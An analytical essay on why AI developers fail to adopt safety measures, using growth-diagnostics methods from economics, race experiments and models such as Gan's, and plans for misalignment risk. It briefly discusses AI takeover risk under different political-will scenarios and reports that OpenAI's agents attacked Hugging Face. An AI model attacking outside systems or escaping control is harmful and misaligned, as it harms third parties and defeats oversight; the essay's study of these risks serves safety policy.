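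George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may only show that most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings larger gains, but countries also gain more by cheating on it, so it needs stronger enforcement. Countries that doubt they can enforce a deep treaty will sign a shallow one and comply with it. Their high compliance would be weak evidence that a demanding treaty could survive without penalties.

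An invented example shows the effect of depth. If a developer would save $1 million by not publishing a safety framework, embarrassment may be enough to make it publish. If it would gain $500 million by secretly ignoring an agreed three-month delay, and its rivals have a 50% chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter it.

The record of AI companies' promises fits this argument fairly well. Most kept the easy promise to publish a safety framework, while four leading developers weakened or dropped the much more demanding pledge to pause. But the ambiguity of Anthropic's thresholds and the industry's inability to meet RAND's highest security standard support Chayes and Chayes, because a penalty would not have helped with either problem. The two positions are compatible when a rule is demanding, because developers may need clear terms and technical help to be able to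 comply, as well as enforcement to make them do it.

### From thousands of clinics to a handful of companies

Tailoring remedies to causes helps modestly in medicine and would probably help less against race pressure. Raising compliance from 60 to 70 patients in 100 helps ten more patients, whatever happens to the other 30. With six frontier developers, the same improvement would raise the expected number that adopt a measure from 3.6 to 4.2. But if the others match the least careful developer, all six need to adopt it, and the chance of that rises only from about 5% to 12% if they decide independently. In practice their decisions would affect one another, and a common rule works by linking those decisions, which tailored programmes for clinics never had to do.

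Wensing thought that tailoring a programme closely to each organisation might help but would be very expensive across a health system. With only six companies, all worth billions, the expense hardly matters. Embedded evaluators could study how each company makes its decisions and revise their view of the obstacles as they went, which Wensing also recommends.

Anyone studying why AI developers leave safety measures unused would need to rely less on what people told them than the medical researchers did. The doctors and nurses in those trials had little to gain by misdescribing their reasons, yet their answers still gave a misleading picture of what had changed. An AI company has a much stronger incentive to misdescribe its reasons. Saying that it lacks guidance may bring it free help, and blaming its rivals may bring sympathy or a rule that suits it, but admitting that it values speed above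 safety would only harm it.

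## How can one choose a remedy when the cause is uncertain or there are several?

If a company's account of its own reasons is unreliable, its conduct may be better evidence. Development economists face a similar problem when a poor country has corrupt officials, bad roads, expensive credit and weak schools all at once, and its government can't fix everything. They can decide what to fix first with a method called growth diagnostics, which looks mainly at how people and firms already behave.

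### Brazil and El Salvador

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments facing several economic problems to start with the one where a slight improvement would bring the largest direct gain, which it calls the binding constraint. Fixing one problem can also make the others better or worse, and economists can rarely predict these side effects. They can sometimes estimate the direct gain, and the larger it is, the less likely side effects are to cancel it out.

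The obvious alternatives are worse. No government has the knowledge or power to fix everything at once, though doing so would work. Fixing whatever is politically easy may achieve nothing. Even fixing the most severe problem can be a mistake. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of a poor country with a huge tax on the aircraft industry. Lowering the tax would help little because the country has hardly any aircraft industry.

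Around 2000, Brazil and El Salvador were both growing slowly after extensive reforms, and both saved and invested little. Investors in Brazil had more projects than they could finance. The overnight interest rate there, after inflation, was over 30% in 1998, and the country had borrowed about as much abroad as lenders would allow. El Salvador was short of profitable things to invest in. Its banks had more money than local firms wanted to borrow, and when emigrants sent more money home, other domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. More saving would therefore help Brazil but do little for El Salvador.

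### Four signs of a binding constraint

Santos and Hani set out four tests in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, crediting them to a 2008 guide by Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner. Each can be turned into something to look for at AI developers.

People will pay or give up a lot to ease the constraint that is holding them back, as Brazilian borrowers did. We would expect a developer that lacks skill to offer large salaries to people who can test models, and one held back by race pressure to spend money and political favours to get a rule that binds its rivals. Where a safety team lacks authority, its members may resign or risk their shares to speak out. Disbelief leaves no such sign, because someone who sees no danger has no reason to give up anything to reduce it.

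A developer's behaviour should also change when the constraint eases or tightens. A promise to halt development is easy to keep while models are far from the danger threshold, but hard once one is about to cross it. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI the highest marks for such promises, 50% each, and the other eight companies 25% or less. By July 2026 three of those four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. If they did so because the thresholds were getting close, the cause was probably race pressure or the safety tax, since a developer has no reason to doubt a danger more as its models approach it.

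A third sign is that people try to get around the constraint. Firms that can't find skilled workers train their own, and a developer without testers may hire a contractor. Anthropic's promise to strengthen its safeguards if rivals do the same looks like an attempt to get around race pressure. OpenAI employees talked to reporters after executives rejected their warnings. A developer worried about cost might apply a filter only to its most dangerous model.

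The last test, called "camels and hippos", looks at which developers use a safety measure. Deserts have camels and few hippos because camels need less water, and an economy short of skilled workers should have few industries that need them. If capacity is the constraint, we would expect to find the measure at well-staffed developers but not at small ones. If it is race pressure, we would expect the users to be developers with a long lead or with customers who can't easily switch. If it is cost, the measure should appear where it is cheap, as data filtering did among biological models. The promises to halt came from large companies, which seems to fit a lack of capacity elsewhere, but writing a promise takes little skill. For example, xAI got its 50% for a heavily hedged statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

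Economists who have used these tests report mixed results. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, complains that the tests seldom produce priorities, because almost any problem can be shown to be a major constraint in some context. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, found after more than a decade of practice that a shortage of finance is particularly hard to disprove. Race pressure is likely to be similarly hard to disprove, since every developer has rivals and can blame them for almost any refusal. Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, concedes that the evidence rarely identifies the constraint conclusively, but finds that it usually reduces the number of plausible candidates. Under this method, anyone who recommends a remedy must also name the constraint they have in mind and give evidence for it.

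### What each cause predicts

Rodrik also recommends asking what each explanation predicts after a shock. The table lists these predictions for five events that could happen to an AI developer. Each row assumes that only one cause is present, and that the law carries penalties large enough to matter. A dagger (†) marks a prediction that another cause in the same column shares.

| Cause | A rival adopts the measure | Its price falls | A law requires it of everyone | Somebody offers free help | Strong evidence of danger appears |
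|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | No change † | No change † | Complies as cheaply as it can † | Declines † | Adopts |
| Race pressure | Adopts | No change † | Adopts readily † | Declines † | Adopts only if the danger outweighs the loss † |
| Safety tax | No change † | Adopts | Complies as cheaply as it can † | Adopts, if the help covers the cost † | Adopts only if the danger outweighs the loss † |
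| Safety team without authority | No change † | No change † | Adopts readily † | Safety staff accept, but the measure goes unused | No change, though safety staff press harder |
| Lack of capacity | No change † | No change † | Tries, but complies late or badly | Adopts † | Tries to adopt and asks for help |

Eighteen of the table's 25 cells have a dagger, so one event seldom identifies the cause. A developer that still doesn't adopt a safety measure after its price falls might have any of four reasons. Similarly, the fact that six companies did not publish a nearly free safety framework shows only that price did not stop them.

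An offer of free help and one later event can be enough to choose a remedy. A developer that declines the offer is probably either unconvinced or racing its rivals, and how it responds when a rival adopts the measure should show which. If the safety staff accept and nothing changes, they probably lack authority, though some companies accept help only for the goodwill. If the developer adopts the measure, it lacked either money or skill. Offering the next developer money without advice would show which, but the answer matters less once the help has worked.

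A developer that believes in the danger but cares little about harm to others would behave much as if the safety tax were the cause. It would adopt the measure when the safety tax fell, and it would comply with a law at as little expense as possible. The difference is in the last column, because even alarming evidence would hardly change its behavior.

Outside a deliberate test, several changes also tend to happen at once, as they did for website encryption and formal verification. An outsider who wants to know why a safety measure goes unused therefore learns more from an offer made to one developer at a chosen time than from a year in which several things changed.

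### When two causes block the same measure

Suppose a newer developer is deciding whether to have outsiders test each model before release. It faces the same costs and the same expected saving of $30 million as the invented developer in the first section, but it also has nobody who can prepare a model for the testers, so K = 0.

| | No common rule (total cost $60 million) | Common rule (total cost $15 million) |
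|---|---|---|
| No help | Unwilling and unable | Willing but unable |
| Free help with preparation | Able but unwilling | Adopts |

Neither remedy works alone. Removing just one cause changes nothing, so by the strict definition the causes are binding only as a pair. Somebody who tried each remedy separately would see both fail and might give up on them. 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, warns against the similar error of calling a medicine ineffective when the doctor misdiagnosed the patient.

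The order also matters. If the rule takes effect before the help arrives, developers who are willing to comply but can't yet do so will break the law. Newly trained staff may move to product work if the help arrives years before the rule, because they have no testing to prepare for. It would be better to pass the rule with a later starting date and provide the help in between. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is a drawback when the cause is race pressure, but it could be useful here if somebody used the time to train people.

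When both the safety tax and race pressure keep developers from using a safety measure, reducing one may make it unnecessary to reduce the other. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers what a leading developer should do after it learns to align very capable AI. If the method has a low safety tax, the developer can give it to its competitors, who will use it. Competitors who are racing hard will refuse a method with a high tax, so the leader may need regulation that requires everyone to use it. It therefore makes sense to try lowering the tax first where that has a good chance of working. But legislation is slow, so work on a common rule has to begin before anyone knows whether the research will succeed.

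Other causes appear only after somebody removes an earlier one. In the 1990s the Dominican Republic made modest reforms and then grew quickly for a decade, thanks to tourism, export factories and money sent home by emigrants. In 2002 a banking crisis ended the boom. Hausmann and colleagues infer that as the economy grew, the country's weak institutions held it back more and more, until they became the binding constraint.

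A developer that sees no danger has no reason to ask how far a safety measure would set it back against rivals. If evidence changes its mind, it then faces race pressure, which is roughly what happened to many of the people who were convinced in 2026. A rule that applies to all developers might then reveal that they lack the capacity to comply, as a rule requiring RAND's highest standard of security would. A remedy may therefore remove a real obstacle without leading to immediate adoption, so the diagnosis has to be repeated after each step.

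### Acting before the cause is known

Someone who can't tell which cause is at work can look for remedies that would help with most of the possible causes. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, started with more than 40 policies and judged each against five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement. It kept 20 that did well in all five. Remedies can be judged against possible causes in the same way.

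A mandate should change what a developer does under four of the five causes, and together with free help it covers all five. Embedded evaluators can also help with four. They can produce evidence for a developer that doubts the danger, show rivals that the developer is keeping its word, give an overruled safety team someone outside the company to hear its concerns, and supply skills the company lacks. They do little about the safety tax. However, a legislature has to pass a mandate, and a developer that doubts the danger may not let evaluators in.

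Fines and subsidies cover fewer causes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares them in an economic model where one company supplies AI to others, which bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. Audits with fines increase spending on safety without public money, but they reduce the profit from using AI, which may slow its spread. Subsidies increase both safety spending and profits but use public money. Either could work on a developer deterred by the cost of a measure or by pressure from rivals, but neither would directly supply missing skill. In this model, competition among the companies that buy the AI generally raises spending on safety, so not all competition in the industry creates race pressure.

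One can also try a remedy on a small scale before committing to an expensive one. Rodrik (2010) notes that in the early 1980s China explicitly marked about half of its economic regulations as experimental. A government could offer free testing to one developer before building a national service, or pay the full cost of a filter on one model for three months. Lawmakers could give a new rule an expiry date. Trials are most useful when the developer's response depends on the cause. Escalating enforcement from a warning to a penalty is partly such a trial.

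A response that doesn't identify the cause can still make some causes more likely than others. In *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*, Dixit (2007) proposes using Bayes' rule to diagnose countries, so that each observation shifts the probability of every possible cause. The table applies this method to an invented developer with a single cause. The developer's assumed probability of declining free help is 90% under disbelief or race pressure, 30% under the safety tax or a lack of authority, and 10% under a lack of capacity. Its assumed probability of not following a rival is 20% under race pressure and 90% under any other cause.

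| Cause | Starting guess | After it declines free help | After it also fails to follow a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 40% | 59% | 24% |
| Safety tax | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Disbelief | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Safety team without authority | 15% | 7% | 14% |
| Lack of capacity | 10% | 2% | 3% |

After the first observation, race pressure looks like the obvious cause. After the second, disbelief is the best guess, though still less likely than not, and anyone who had already spent everything on a common rule might regret it. But if a disaster could come within 6 to 12 months, as Amodei feared in September, a year-long trial might finish too late to help prevent it.

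### Plans for different levels of political will

The right remedy also depends on how much companies and governments are willing to do, which is uncertain. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans for preventing an AI takeover by the political will they require. The last column adds the remedies for non-adoption that seem to fit each level.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety work | Remedies that fit |
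|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, in close cooperation | About 10 years | A common rule between countries |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A national mandate |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Measures that the leader can apply within months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little computing power | Hardly any | Cheap measures that need little approval |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Evidence that creates more will |

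Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. *Ten people on the inside* suggests that in a situation like Plan D, ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk from a careless company, especially if the many worried people outside it produced research that the ten could use directly.

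Others have put more work into the most demanding plan. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the advice as slowing everything down until the world is ready. The accompanying roadmap, however, prepares for Plan C, which assumes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely result, even if that company follows its advice.

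It is reasonable to prepare for both. On Greenblatt's figures, shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 6.8 points. If there were a 50% chance of ending up with Plan D, making it 10 points safer would cut the overall risk by 5 points. The choice depends on which of these a person can achieve, so an engineer at an AI company and a diplomat would reasonably choose differently.

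### Spreading effort, and spreading it too thin

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans that fail if any one of their assumptions is false. It lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, including that capabilities will not make sudden large jumps, that tests can reveal dangerous abilities, and that Google will devote enough computing power to alignment even when it could do something more profitable. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be only 43%.

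The essay recommends combining several actions that rely on different conditions, so that one can work when the others fail. If three actions each had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 94%. The real chance is lower if the same thing can defeat all three. For example, free testing and a cheaper filter both assume a developer that wants to be safer, so both would fail if the cause is disbelief. It would be better to combine either one with a common rule.

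Much of this spreading can happen across organisations. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* argues that any of four kinds of work can improve the odds (alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security). *Plan 1 and Plan 2* adds that people should look at what others neglect, and claims that far more money goes into making the race safer than into stopping it. If so, even someone who thinks stopping the race is less likely to succeed might do more good by giving an extra dollar to that plan.

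Hausmann and colleagues, by contrast, reject a "spray-gun approach" because governments have limited political capital and should use it on the bottleneck. CFG chose its 20 policies for their breadth and also tells governments not to pick only a few, since many of them depend on one another and carrying out part of the programme may not bring even part of the benefit.

Whether they are right depends on how much money a remedy needs before it has any effect. Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on remedies for the developer that declined help and ignored its rival. If each remedy needs $5 million to work, spending $2 million on each of the five achieves nothing, while fully funding the remedies for disbelief and race pressure, the two likeliest causes, would succeed about 65% of the time. If each remedy needs only $2 million, funding all five is certain to include the right one. Legislation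 resembles the first case because a partly finished statute has no effect, while evidence, guidance and research on cheaper filters can often do some good in small amounts. A small organisation is therefore usually better off concentrating on one remedy, as long as somebody checks that the other organisations haven't all chosen the same one.

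## What goes wrong when the cause is misread?

Concentrating on one remedy makes sense only if the diagnosis is roughly right. Two invented developers show what can happen when it isn't. Both refuse the same safety measure, which would cost each $3 million. Developer A expects the measure to avert $6 million of harm but would lose $12 million of business to rivals. Developer B thinks the danger is small, so it expects to avert only $1 million of harm, but it would lose no business to rivals, perhaps because its customers can't easily switch. The table applies the condition for adoption to both, in millions of dollars.

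| Remedy | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 < 15, declines | 1 < 3, declines |
| The measure becomes free | 6 < 12, declines | 1 > 0, adopts |
| Belief in the danger doubles | 12 < 15, declines | 2 < 3, declines |
| Common rule without penalties, which rivals obey | 6 > 3, adopts | 1 < 3, declines |
| The same rule with an expected fine of 4 | 10 > 3, adopts | 5 > 3, adopts |

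Making the measure free and doubling A's belief would still not be enough, because the two sides would only be level at 12. A needs a common rule that its rivals obey. Suppose B is one of these rivals. If the rule carries no penalty, B ignores it, so A expects to lose customers to B and ignores it too. If B expected a fine of more than $2 million, it would comply, and then A would as well. An observer who saw only the rule without a penalty might wrongly conclude that common rules work on neither company.

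### Race pressure mistaken for disbelief

A company that keeps taking a risk can look as if it doesn't believe in the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examined how people behave when they know the exact risk but have a rival. Participants recruited online played in pairs as companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

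Players who won or tied after playing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The more often they had played Unsafe, the more likely the setback was. For someone who played Unsafe in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Moving from the 60% group to the 90% group is a bit like showing a developer conclusive evidence that the danger is one and a half times as large as they thought.

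The analysis covered 338 participants, and those in the 60% and 90% groups played Unsafe about equally often. People's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their play either. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered both tests before collecting the data. They added the 10% group later, and it played Unsafe modestly more often than the other two, so people did not ignore the risk altogether.

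The rules of the game help explain the result. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who also plays Safe throughout gets 59 points, with 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize. A player who plays Unsafe just once wins the whole prize but risks a setback. In the 90% group that risk is 10%, and the player gets about 99 points on average, compared with about 103 in the 60% group. The extra danger therefore lowers the player's average by about 4 points, while letting the opponent get ahead loses the player about 50.

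The opponent's last move seemed to matter more than the level of risk. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. But this finding is exploratory because the researchers looked for it after their original hypotheses had failed. The type of analysis they had planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still, since players who were behind took more risks mainly when both players had just played Safe.

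Also, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most of the harm from an AI accident would fall on other people. That gives a developer less self-interest in responding to evidence of danger, though some people may be more careful with other people's lives than with a bonus of a few pounds. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely they would have played without one.

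Answering each careless release with another report on the danger may not help, because a racing developer may already accept what the report says. Governments could also accept the danger and keep racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in a future race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

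### Race pressure mistaken for cost or weak governance

A racing developer can also look short of money or badly governed. Those problems would call for cheaper safety measures, a larger safety budget or stronger oversight. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to work out how much such remedies would achieve in a race.

In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so developers in a slower race have more of it when they reach each dangerous level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a large commercial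 prize, and a developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win.

Gan assumes that the race lasts 18 months at full speed and that it has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The results below follow from these and other assumptions and are not forecasts.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
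|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One holds back, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All must spend 25% on safety, but may choose their speed | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule on speed, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule on speed, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

To see why racing developers go so fast, compare what it takes to make them accept one more month of delay. Gan adds up the danger over the whole race as a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. With N developers, each will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces H by at least

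N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly rate at which developers discount future profits, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Gan's values give 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825. Under a common rule, the developers would accept the delay if it reduced H by r, or 0.0025, which is 1/33 as much.

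The two parts of the formula correspond to different reasons developers leave safety measures unused. The first part exceeds r because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. This is a low w in the condition for adoption, which liability might correct. The second part reflects race pressure, the contest for the prize.

Making every developer spend five times as much on safety reduces the risk by about 21 percentage points. But developers respond to the lower danger by going faster, until they are using all the computing power that safety doesn't take. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

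More productive safety research has a similar drawback. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old speed. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk, so someone who mistakes race pressure for a safety tax still gets most of the benefit they hoped for.

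Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, whose controls, auditors and board committees suit a company with weak governance. The Accord lets each developer choose its own speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Its audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety effort, within roughly the limits the table shows. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, and the model can't represent the possibility that an audit exposes an imminent disaster and stops a release.

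The 6% figure applies only if the race takes 69 months instead of 18. If governments would accept only 12 months of delay, the best common rule would leave a risk of 47%, not much lower than the 53.6% under compulsory safety spending. A rule on speed therefore has a large advantage only if governments are willing to hold AI back for years.

The results also depend on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If full-speed racing had a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower that chance to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest's share of the difference between racing and coordinating would also fall, from 65% to 44%. These shares are averages over two orders, because the result depends on whether the contest is removed from the model before or after each developer is made to count all the danger it creates. At the lower level of danger, more than half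 of the problem comes from developers ignoring the danger they impose on one another, so it would be a mistake to treat it as race pressure alone.

Other results follow partly from how Gan set up the model. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing power on research, which largely guarantees that the contest looks important. The developers also pick one research share for the whole race, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and reward restraint. A single developer that holds back might therefore achieve more in reality than in Gan's model, provided its rivals can see it holding back.

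### Subsidies that reduce safety

Suppose a government thinks developers neglect safety because computing power is expensive, so it subsidizes computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what could happen. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning a race, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. The subsidy covers both uses.

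The result depends on how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system grows more capable. The model represents this with a number, θ. If a developer multiplies its computing power by c and keeps the same split, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

c^(α − θβ),

where α measures how well safety improves with computing power and β does the same for performance. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that cheap chips lead a developer to buy four times as much computing power. If θ is 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 rise to about 5.7 to 1, so the chance of avoiding a disaster goes from 80% to 85%. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the chance drops to 67%. In the second case, the extra safety research can't keep up with the extra capability.

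Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising only the more careful developer often reduces safety when that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rivals. The rivals cut corners to keep up, and the subsidised developer may not be able to make up for it. A subsidy large enough to leave the rivals almost no chance of winning makes a disaster very unlikely, because the winner no longer has to hurry. That result assumes the winner doesn't value speed for its own sake, and such a subsidy would leave one company dominant. The findings come from computer calculations at many test points, not from mathematical proofs.

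None of this applies directly to a subsidy for a particular safety measure, such as a free filter or paid testing. Such a subsidy lowers C without making it cheaper to race, unless the developer spends the savings on performance.

### Do new measures hold back only careful developers?

A more radical argument holds that safety research can backfire even when it produces measures that work. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* reasons that, without regulation, only cautious developers will adopt the new measures. They slow down, reckless developers overtake them, and the leading company ends up more reckless than it would have been without the research. The argument has four premises:

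- Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than those with less capable AI.
- Cautious developers advance more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless developers are likelier to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers adopt more of the new measures than reckless ones do.

In 2026, being ahead did not obviously help an AI company extend its lead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported early in the year that Anthropic had the highest-ranked model on a composite of ten tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), the independent firm that runs the index, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored six points more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while Fable 5.1 scored three more than Fable 5, so the company that was behind had improved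 faster. These rankings cover only models that the companies had released or shared with testers. A lead might also start to compound once AI does most of the research.

Caution probably hasn't slowed developers down much, either. The Future of Life Institute gave its best safety grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic and OpenAI also led Artificial Analysis's September index with 53 points each. DeepSeek, which failed on safety, scored 36. Rich companies can afford both safety and capability, so this comparison doesn't show that safety measures have no effect on capability. Claude Fable 5 provides more direct evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first in June on a test of real-world work tasks, even though 2% of the tasks fell back to a weaker model.

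The essay calls this perhaps its weakest premise. It defends the premise by citing Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, after which the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Caution did hurt Anthropic in that case, but the caution consisted of refusing a customer's terms rather than adopting a new safety technique.

The evidence also covers only measures that were not too burdensome for developers to keep. When a commitment threatened to become too burdensome, the leading companies weakened it before it could make them fall behind, as they did with their pledges to pause. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry relax its standards.

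Reckless developers are more dangerous almost by definition, but the most and least careful companies may differ too little to support the argument. The Future of Life Institute gave no company a grade above C− for existential safety. OpenAI was one of its three best-graded companies, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

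Uneven adoption is the best-supported of the four premises. Companies' safety frameworks differ widely in quality, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. But some measures, such as training with human feedback, spread without any law. A framework can also be weak because a company is short of staff, in which case help would reduce the unevenness.

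The argument is therefore plausible for measures that cause long delays, but weak for those that demand almost nothing of developers. It supports pairing demanding measures with a common rule, but is a poor reason to stop looking for less demanding ones. In Gan's main example, one developer that holds back makes the industry safer overall, because its rivals slow down somewhat too. But all developers in Gan's model are equally careful, so it leaves out the danger that a reckless company takes the lead.

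*When is AI safety research harmful* describes another way research can backfire, even when developers are cautious. Suppose a developer will release a model if it puts the risk of catastrophe below 5%, but the public would be better off without the release even at 4%. At 8%, the developer waits. If research then lowers the risk to 4%, the developer releases the model and exposes the public to a danger it would otherwise have avoided for the time being. But if race pressure would have led the developer to release the model at 8% anyway, the same research halves the danger. Whether the research helps depends on what the developer would have done without it, so a wrong diagnosis can mislead researchers as well as regulators.

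### Remedies that miss in the other direction

People who expect every developer to be racing can make the opposite mistake. They impose a common rule on a developer that doesn't believe in the danger, and it will then do the least that the law accepts. European regulation does not seem to have persuaded Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index while its leaders played down frontier risk. This is only suggestive, because the compliance deadlines had not yet arrived when the institute collected its evidence. As the deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, but the reviewers judged that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

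Penalties can make an unconvinced developer comply if the regulator can tell what compliance means and the penalty is large enough. California's SB 53 has problems with both. According to Stelling and colleagues, it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation when a framework says that the company "may consider" an action. Developer B would comply only if it expected a fine of more than $2 million, and a $1 million fine would have little effect on a company that could lose $50 million to its rivals.

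Raising the fine doesn't help if the developer can't carry out the measure. Suppose Developer C expects the measure to avert $6 million of harm at a cost of $3 million and fears no rival, but employs nobody who can test its model. C already wants to adopt the measure, and a $5 million fine would take away money that could have hired several testers. C might then commission a worthless test to satisfy the regulator, or stop admitting that it needs help. Either would make its real problem harder to see. Kagan and Scholz warned regulators about a similar mismatch.

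Jensen and colleagues mention earlier work on AI races that compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk in some conditions, but only taxes could hold back innovation more than was worthwhile. That makes a penalty the more dangerous choice when nobody is sure why a developer isn't complying.

The damage from offering help to an unwilling developer is less obvious. The developer can tell the public and the government that it is working with safety experts, which may delay an effective rule.

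### Why a failed remedy proves little

Adoption is a yes-or-no decision, so a remedy can bring a developer much closer to adopting a measure without any visible result. At first, the measure would cost Developer A $9 million more than A expects it to save. A campaign presenting evidence of the danger doubles A's belief in it and cuts the gap to $3 million, but A still declines, and the people who ran the campaign may decide that evidence is useless.

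They would be wrong, because the campaign has made a weaker rule sufficient. Before the campaign, a common rule had to reduce A's losses to rivals from $12 million to less than $3 million. Now it only has to reduce them to less than $9 million, which might be possible even if some rivals evade the rule. If the campaigners stop supplying evidence, A's belief may fade before anyone proposes such a rule.

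The right remedy can also fail because there was too little of it. Developer B declines when its belief in the danger doubles but would adopt if its belief more than tripled. In Fernández Domingos and Han's results, the group facing a 10% risk behaved somewhat differently from the groups facing 60% and 90%. Someone who saw only the two higher-risk groups might make a similar mistake and conclude that people in a race never respond to risk. Further evidence may change little when the danger is already high, but it might have mattered more at a lower level.

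The overall adoption rate can be misleading when developers have different reasons for refusing a measure. Suppose ten developers refuse one, and cost is the obstacle for only two of them. Making the measure free wins over both, so it works for every developer it suited, but overall adoption is only 20%. A government that had expected 80% might cancel the programme. It would do better to find out what the two had in common and try something else on the other eight.

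A remedy's failure is evidence against at most one cause, and only if the remedy was strong enough and reached the developer. It is very little evidence about untried remedies. Companies that dislike regulation have a reason to obscure this, since they can use the failure of a voluntary scheme to argue that nobody can govern AI. The race models predict that a scheme with no penalties and no limit on speed will fail, and they predict a much better result from a rule that has both.

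### Which mistakes are hardest to undo

If a developer already believed in a danger, a report on it wastes some money and a few months but does little other harm. An exaggerated report is worse, because developers who notice the exaggeration may discount the next warning, even if it is accurate.

A fine that targets the wrong cause is harder to undo. The regulator can return the money, but the resentment that Kagan and Scholz warned about may last. A law is also slow to amend once companies have built their compliance departments around it. Lawmakers can limit this damage by putting the technical details in rules that a regulator can revise.

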